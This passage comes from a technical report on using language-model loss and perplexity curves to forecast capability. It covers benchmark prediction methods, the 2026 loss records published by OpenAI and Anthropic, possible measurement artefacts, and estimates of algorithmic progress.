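| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
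| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 33% | 59% |
| Result | right | wrong | right |

The loss falls with each increase in model size, but the medium model gets the question wrong because it has also learned that one of the wrong answers is plausible.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how common this is in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result of each step. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. When that result was divided by the total for the listed options, only about 40 percent did. Converting the shares into right and wrong answers lowered the correlations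 further. Other benchmarks followed the same pattern, and the measures ranked in the same order in at least 82 percent of comparisons.

The Brier score did little to restore the connection, because it also depends on the wrong options. Du's team likewise found that a gradual measure did not remove the jump in MMLU. Du attributes the difficulty to a threshold in the overall loss, while Schaeffer attributes it to competition between answers to the same question, and both explanations could be true.

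Adding more questions doesn't remove the problem either. When probability shifts from one wrong answer to another, the effect on the model's score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer, so these effects may not cancel out over a large test. In principle, a developer could forecast the probability of each wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as models grow, which might make such forecasts easier. However, at a given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

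### Whether the right token ranks first

The same issue arises when a model writes text freely. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.28. A program that always picks the most likely token will pick the correct one if every other token has a lower probability, but will pick a different token if that one has 0.35. The loss on the correct token is the same in both cases.

Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, therefore measured how often the correct token is among a model's k likeliest choices. They call this proportion RBP_k. Across 24 models from four families and on four datasets, it followed a power law in the number of non-embedding parameters, N:

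−log RBP_k ∝ N^(−α)

A prediction counted as a success if the correct token was among the model's k most likely tokens. For k from 1 to 100, the power law fit about as well as the usual one for loss. The exponent was below 0.1 for k = 1, which is close to the exponent for loss, and about 0.2 for k = 100. As models grow, they therefore improve faster at placing the correct token in the top 100 than at ranking it first. The law broke down when k approached the size of the vocabulary, because almost every token then counts as a success.

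For ordinary text, ranking and loss improve together, so loss is a reasonable proxy for ranking. But the formula, like a loss curve without a floor, can't hold at every scale, because it implies that a large enough model would always rank the correct token first.

The ranking law also suggests how steady progress can look like a jump. If a task requires N tokens in a row to be correct, and each is correct independently with probability RBP₁, the chance of success is RBP₁ to the power N. For 20 tokens:

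| Share of tokens ranked first | Chance of 20 in a row |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes are not independent, because one wrong step often leads to others and some answers can be worded in many ways. The calculation still shows why a small gain in next-token prediction can matter a lot for a long task, but it doesn't explain Du's MMLU threshold, since a multiple-choice question needs only one choice.

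### Predicting scores through loss or directly from compute

If overall loss is too general a measure, a developer can use the loss on the task itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted scores in two steps. They first fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss, the number of bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answers to the test questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy.

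The fits used 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Together, the small models used less than 1 percent of the targets' compute.

The next table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns compare the method's errors with those of a version that uses loss on C4 web text instead of task loss, both as percentages of the actual score.

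| Task | Predicted score | Actual score | Error using task loss | Error using C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
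| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 17.5% | 3.9% |

On the first four tasks, the predictions were within about 2 points for both models. On the other four, they missed by 6.9 points on average. Errors in the two steps can compound. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the first step predicted a task loss 7.0 percent too high, and the second would have given an accuracy 7.6 percent too low even with the right loss. The combined prediction was off by 16.9 percent.

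Bhagia and colleagues preferred task loss because it worked best on MMLU, the test they cared about most. But the ordinary web loss did better on average over all eight tasks, with errors of 3.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.4 percent for the larger one, compared with 5.9 and 6.1 percent for task loss. A general loss can therefore predict even scores on individual tasks well, provided the small and large models share a training recipe. The team also left out two tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the small models' scores did not improve steadily with scale.

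Tasks whose loss fluctuated most over the last ten saved copies of the largest small model tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82, so this noise partly indicated which forecasts would fail. When the team reduced the small models' compute from 3.2 to 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's, the MMLU error rose from 1.3 to about 12 percent.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. Their formula links accuracy, Q, directly to compute:

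−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the score is first adjusted so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. With four options, a raw score of 40 percent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 percent. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If −ln Q starts at 4 and halves with each step up in compute, accuracy rises from 2 percent to 14, 37, 61 and then 78 percent.

The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 4.7 percent, ranging from 0.6 percent on a set of science questions to 13.4 percent on a coding test. In a separate comparison, the direct formula's average error was 2.0 percent, while the two-step methods had average errors of 6.4 and 6.7 percent. That 2.0 percent is close to the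 direct formula's average on multiple-choice tests alone, so the harder coding and mathematics tests probably counted for little in the comparison. The two-step curves often fit the small runs more closely but still predicted the large ones less accurately.

Bhagia's team had reached the opposite conclusion. Their single-step method, which used a different formula, did worse than their two-step method on four of the eight tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model. They also extrapolated further, to a model that used about 200 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, compared with 6.7 times for Krajewski. The Apple results are good evidence for the single-step method over short extrapolations, but they don't show which method is better over long ones.

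Loss can still be relevant to capability even when accuracy is predicted directly. Krajewski and colleagues found that evaluation loss and the probability of the correct answer both tracked accuracy closely in their own models. Their method works because loss and accuracy both depend on compute when the training recipe stays the same. When they trained models only on C4, scores on eight general tests rose clearly above chance while scores on coding and mathematics tests stayed at chance, a gap that a falling loss on web text would not have revealed.

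The direct formula can't predict when a model will start to succeed at a task, either. The team fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a compute level that varied by task.

### Capability gains at the same loss

Everything so far concerns base models, but most people use models that have been through post-training. As Huang and colleagues note, post-training turns a general predictor of text into a specialist in answering requests, so the finished model's perplexity can't replace the base model's as an indicator of capability. Researchers studying current models therefore have to compare a finished model's capability with its base model's loss.

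*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) did this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The sample includes every such model with a published base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the computer Ivanov used. The ECI is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

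Ivanov fitted a linear formula:

ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The loss is adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient c is the yearly gain in capability among models whose base models predict text equally well. The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in ECI (R² = 0.90). The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0).

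Epoch AI describes a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. By Ivanov's estimate, a year of other improvements added about that much even without any gain in text prediction.

Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year (90 percent interval: 11.6 to 14.9). Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52 percent in the title (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent).

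The main result hardly changed with the choice of test text. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures (code, web text and miscellaneous text), each made from three datasets of text written after every model's training cutoff. Loss on one mixture correlated strongly with loss on the others. This matters because critics had objected to OpenAI's use of code as a test text. They argued that because newer models train on more code, their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Losses on the individual datasets correlated less strongly than losses on the mixtures, which fits Huang's finding that narrow texts predict some abilities better than others.

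In the study, base-model loss and release date together account for most of the differences in capability among the 19 models. A given loss corresponded to a higher capability in 2026 than in 2025, so no fixed conversion from perplexity to capability can hold for long.

The size of the yearly gain is less certain. The estimate comes from 19 models over 18 months. Simple changes to the method had little effect on it, but restricting the sample to one laboratory changed it more. The error bars included 52 percent each time, but they are wide because there are so few models.

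The date coefficient also reflects everything that changed over time apart from the base model's loss. Better post-training and longer reasoning before each answer are the most likely causes. Developers may also have added more worked problems to pretraining, which could help a model reason without much affecting its loss on web pages. If measured loss is an imprecise guide to base-model quality, and newer models tend to have better base models, the coefficient will also include some of that improvement.

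The 52 percent figure also compares two different groups of models. The 6.9 points come from all 19 models, including small ones, while the 13.3 points come from only the best model at each date. If new post-training methods helped small models more than large ones, the ratio would overstate the gain at the frontier.

Closed models may behave differently, and Ivanov doesn't assume that the result carries over to them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The estimate doesn't include either model's loss, but it shows that a new flagship model can take less training compute than the last one.

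Ivanov did the study because OpenAI had proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity. If the open-weight result applied to closed models, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress, since the gains at fixed loss would continue. Those gains might even speed up, because developers would have more reason to spend money on post-training and longer reasoning. Ivanov also mentions that developers could make perplexity artificially high. In the extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

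## What do the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show?

OpenAI's base models improved only slightly at predicting code between 2023 and 2025, then improved quickly in 2026. Anthropic's improved more steadily, and their progress sped up less. Both companies plotted loss against date instead of compute, so the records show how fast the models improved but can't be used to test a scaling law. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is that progress stalled and then several delayed improvements arrived at once, though AI-assisted research may have contributed to the later gains.

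### OpenAI's record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on 22 November 2026 and acknowledged that it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The record covers 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, all scored on the same fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The rounded values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both companies' charts by the Chinese outlet 机器之心.

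| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The loss fell by less than 0.01 from GPT-4 to o3, then by 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

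In hindsight, Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

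Pachocki's post also lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

- Losses are hard to compare across laboratories. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily fix this with a shared test set.
- A loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on. A value of 0.76 doesn't tell them whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network.
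- The measure misses advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, so nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove.

The unknown floor also makes past progress hard to judge. A fall from 0.88 to 0.76 closes about 43% of the gap to the floor if the floor is 0.6, but only about 21% if it is 0.3.

### The turn in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, plotted against release date. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased model. Its loss was well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

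The ratio is uncertain because the second line covers only about nine months. METR estimates it at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A cruder check gives 3.7, near the bottom of that range. The loss fell by 0.018 a year between the releases of GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and by 0.066 a year between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026).

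Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows at a steady rate, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly improvement gets smaller.

The next table shows how quickly compute would have to grow, under such a law, to produce the losses that OpenAI reported. It assumes that ten times more compute removes 43 percent of the loss above the floor, as in Brandfonbrener's fit to the code dataset StarCoder, and starts from a loss of 0.88, close to that of GPT-4.5. The floors are guesses. "Compute" here includes better training methods and data, counted as the amount of extra compute that would have the same effect.

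| Assumed floor | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth needed for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 8.7 times |
| 0.6 | 1.4 times | 28 times |

The middle column is surprisingly low. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They estimated that better data made training 12 times as efficient and that better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year, without any increase in computing power. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss on code, so the comparison is loose. Even so, OpenAI's slow progress from 2022 to 2025 needs explaining as much as its fast progress in 2026.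 The fast progress looks ordinary if the loss floor is low, but extraordinary if it is high.

### Why a chart by date can't test a scaling law

Hoffmann's formula predicts loss from parameters (N) and training tokens (D) for one training recipe, and a model's release date determines none of these. A steeper line on a chart of loss against release date could mean that compute grew faster along an unchanged curve, that a new recipe moved the company to a lower curve, or both. The chart could also look the same if the scaling law had failed and a better recipe happened to make up for the failure.

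Plotting losses by release date can also misrepresent progress in pretraining. A developer can build several products on one base model, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses. If a base model stays in use for a year, the plot shows no progress for that year, even if the developer's researchers were improving pretraining. Loss also depends on what size of model a company chooses to sell. GPT-5.2 came out later than GPT-4.5 but had a higher loss, close to GPT-4's. One possible reason is that OpenAI had gone back to smaller models, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

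Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training operations. Such a chart would separate growth in compute from everything else, but it wouldn't test a scaling law in N and D, because each point would come from a different recipe. To test one, OpenAI would have to fit a curve to small runs of a single recipe and compare the prediction with the large run's loss, as it did for GPT-4.

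### Anthropic's record

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as the Japanese news site oaoage explains in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The losses below and the scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), come from 机器之心.

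| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
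| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show whose models are better, because the companies tested on different code and possibly used different tokenizers or units. These differences also make raw slopes hard to compare. Percentage changes in loss are safer to compare because a change of unit cancels out, though different loss floors can still distort them.

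| Yearly fall in loss | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 2.4% | 7% |
| 2026, released models only | 18% | 9–12% |
| 2026, to the November internal model | 22% | 17% |

The OpenAI figures use METR's fitted slopes and a loss of 0.88 in February 2026. For Anthropic, the earlier period runs from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and the later period starts there. The rate for Anthropic's released models is 12 percent if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, and 9 percent if it dates from November, when Anthropic announced it.

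OpenAI's rate of decline in loss rose about sevenfold among released models, while Anthropic's rose less than twofold. With internal models included, Anthropic's rate rose between two and three times. 机器之心 says Anthropic's curve turned sharply downwards in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR more cautiously added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

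The percentages support METR's reading, but Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and an average over those 14 months doesn't show when the drop happened. If most of it came in early 2026, Anthropic's trend changed more sharply than the table suggests.

### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Kaplan's post uses them, with two other OpenAI models, to show what a loss curve misses:

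| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The base model's loss doesn't include that training. o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, for a difference in loss of 0.002. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also credits much of the 22 points to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet both had a loss of 0.279, but the later model scored 10.5 points higher.

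A lower loss still helped. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower, scored 10 points higher. o3, a reasoning model, then beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with a worse base model. This comparison covers only four OpenAI products, which also differ in their other training, so it can't show how much base-model loss or reasoning training contributes in general. Ivanov's regression on open-weight models is better suited to estimating that, and it also shows large gains at a fixed loss.

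In 2026 the gap between loss and capability reverses. OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend at that point. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ in how effectively they use a large number of output tokens, as well as in how well the base model predicts text. A model that uses its output well can write out intermediate steps, check them and start again, which improves its scores on most benchmarks but doesn't affect its loss on fixed text.

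On that account, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from better use of output, and more of its progress in 2026 came from better base models. Capability could rise at a fairly steady rate while the loss stayed flat and later dropped. The idea fits GPT-4o and o3 well. METR presents it as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. Testing it would require a separate measure of how much each model gains from a longer output.

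### More compute, or research that arrived together

gw offers an explanation for OpenAI's turn that needs nothing new in 2026 except a company getting back on track. It has three parts. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw treats as common knowledge. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Finally, OpenAI had more compute than it had been using for pretraining, and could spend it on a series of larger runs once the problems were fixed. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that outsiders usually put the length of a company's largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for such a series. gw doesn't say that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises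 METR for leaving it out.

This explanation makes three testable predictions. First, the break should be sharp at OpenAI and weaker at a company that never stalled, and Anthropic's curve does show a weaker break. Second, the loss before the break should fall more slowly than normal research would produce, and the comparison with Patel and Han's estimates suggests that it did. Third, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements and the spare compute. The unreleased model at 0.732 shows that the decline hadn't ended by November 2026.

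gw's account combines compute and research, and the two would leave different traces. If OpenAI had only added compute, its new models would lie on the old curve of loss against compute, further to the right. If the research mattered, they would lie below the old curve. OpenAI's chart can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the table of assumed floors shows why the size of the jump doesn't settle it either. A growth rate of 3.6 times a year is easy to believe for compute alone, and one of 28 times isn't.

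Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far less, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has become the main source of capability gains, so a model's loss now indicates its ability better than its training compute does. This evidence suggests that research has contributed more than compute to Anthropic's gains. But McCandlish's upper limit doesn't show how much compute grew from one model to the next, and it doesn't cover OpenAI.

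### AI-assisted research

Another possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research that lowers the loss. The best evidence concerns Anthropic. METR investigated the company with access to internal data. It estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from that investigation that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration. Cotra did not work on the investigation. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and a plausible link to AI-automated research rather than growth in compute.

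If AI assistance were the main cause, several companies should speed up around the time their coding agents became good, and the speed-up should continue and perhaps grow. Anthropic's three internal models fit this pattern, with loss falling from 0.238 to 0.225 in three months. But these are only three data points, and a better training recipe or a larger model could produce the same fall.

AI assistance is a more natural explanation for the later part of OpenAI's 2026 decline than for its start. A model released in February or March 2026 had to finish months of pretraining first, and researchers had to test its recipe before that, so the start of the decline reflects work done largely in 2025, with weaker agents. Pachocki also writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive in 2027. That would be an odd thing to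 write if such an avalanche had already caused the 2026 decline.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread of short posts, gives a different explanation for the capability scores in reply to METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI-assisted research. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's increase may also be an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or so after OpenAI's.

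That argument weakens the case for AI assistance based on capability scores, but it can't explain a falling pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so something else must have improved the base models. Loss is better evidence in this respect, though it doesn't separate the effects of compute, data and research.

### Possible measurement artefacts

Mowshowitz reports that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text.

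A change of tokenizer could have hidden earlier progress. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice as many vocabulary entries at GPT-4o, and critics worry that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an uncorrected loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o would be equivalent to 0.859 with the old tokenizer, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. This error would make the loss trend before 2026 look flatter than it was. But it would appear as a single step in 2024, so it could not produce a decline that continues through several models in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

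Ord has also pointed out that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. If so, the drop in 2026 would be smaller on books or news articles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give good reason to take this seriously, because they found that training data affects a model's loss on one text relative to another far more than its architecture does. Patel and Han didn't use loss in their comparison because they were varying the training data and didn't think a fixed test text would be fair. However, Ivanov's results for open-weight models hardly changed between code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. Anthropic's curve can't be used to test Ord's point because it also uses code.

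A small sample is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI scored every model on the same text, so chance is unlikely to lower the loss by more than 0.1 across a series of new models. The greater risk is that a small, private sample may be unusual. For example, if OpenAI trained newer models on later versions of its codebase, those models could predict the held-out files better only because they had seen similar ones. That would lower the loss across the whole sample.

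The training recipe can distort a base model's loss too. Kaplan mentions how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, training objectives other than next-token prediction, and differences in format between the test text and the training text. Each can raise the measured loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. They would create a trend only if they changed in a consistent direction from one model to the next, and neither company's figures show whether they did.

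OpenAI could test most of these doubts without training new models. It still has the 13 base models and could score them all, in bits per byte, on several kinds of recent text. If loss fell much less on prose than on code in 2026, Ord's objection is right.

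## How far can loss curves support forecasts of AI capability?

Forecasters can use a loss curve to predict the loss of a developer's next base model if the training recipe stays the same. The curve is much less useful for predicting what that model will be able to do or when it will appear. To predict when models will gain an ability, forecasters also have to estimate how fast compute will grow, how quickly training methods will improve and how much post-training will add. Extrapolating benchmark scores avoids those steps and can be fairly accurate about six months ahead, but it doesn't account for changes in how developers build models.

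### From compute to capability

A capability forecast based on loss starts with an estimate of the compute, data and training methods developers will have on some future date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large pretraining runs doubles about every nine months. A shortage of money, chips or electricity could end that trend.

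Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, so a slowdown in one would probably slow the other. A forecaster who treats the two as independent will get too narrow a range. The supply of text is also uncertain. Patel and Han point out that developers can filter a fixed collection of text only so far, and that pretraining progress could stall if machine-written text adds little, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

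The next step is to predict loss from compute. The prediction can be off by less than 1 percent for a run 300 times larger than those used to fit the curve, but only if the training recipe stays fixed, and frontier developers keep changing theirs. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

The forecaster then has to estimate ability from loss. This works better for averages over many tests than for single tests, and it fails for an ability that appears only below a loss no model has reached yet.

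Finally, post-training and the software around the model affect capability. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, with a simple program that let the model run commands and edit files. It solved about 33 percent of the problems, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62.2 percent. The base model's loss can't explain any of that gap, because it was the same in both systems.

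A developer who waits until pretraining ends can skip the early steps, because the loss is then known and only the last two steps are uncertain. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

### Estimating progress in training methods

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less compute a developer needs this year to reach last year's perplexity. Old benchmarks suit this measurement because papers have reported perplexity on the same few texts for many years.

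Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations on WikiText and the Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023. They extended Hoffmann's formula so that parameters and training tokens both become more effective over time. In simplified form:

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with a model e^(gt) times smaller and a training text e^(ht) times smaller. Since C = 6ND, the compute required falls by a factor of e^((g+h)t), halving every ln 2/(g + h) years.

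Ho's team estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes training about 2.8 times as efficient each year, or 5.3 and 1.8 times at the ends of the interval. Growth in compute still contributed more to the fall in perplexity than better methods did.

The formula assumes that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, based on Ho's work, and tried to trace it to particular innovations. Their experiments on small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and innovations they found in other papers added less than another factor of 10.

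Much of the missing gain came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Transformers' loss falls with a larger exponent, so their advantage grows with compute. By including such effects, Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

A small difference in exponents is enough to produce a large saving. Suppose the excess loss is a × C^(−p) with an old method and b × C^(−q) with a new one, and both have the same floor. To match a run that uses the new method and compute C, the old method needs an amount C′ for which a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q). The saving is

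C′/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p is 0.15 and q is 0.18, the saving grows as C^0.2. If two methods are equally good at 10²² operations, the saving reaches a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, even if nobody has improved either method.

### Davidson's reply

Scale-dependent methods matter most in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI systems do AI research and improve software faster and faster while the amount of computing hardware hardly changes. Many models of this process depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of inputs to AI research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually dies out if it is below 1.

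Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that they do. Compute would stay almost constant during such an explosion, so new methods would not get the extra boost that growing training runs have given them in the past. Estimates of r from past data are therefore too high, but Davidson argues that the error is probably small because it depends on how much compute grows between the old and new models in each comparison.

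Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would apply the 2026 methods to a run of 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that run, the gain is 2.5-fold.

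On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is 24 percent below the larger one. This would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91, so in this example a one-year gap between models is enough to change the prediction. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the correction smaller. Nobody outside the companies can check that guess, and Davidson asks them to publish the data needed to test it.

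The effect of scale is far larger in Ho's data because they span 11 years of rapidly growing compute. A saving that includes this effect is appropriate when forecasting for a company whose compute keeps growing, but it is too high for small models or for a future in which compute stops growing.

### How the benchmark can bias the estimate

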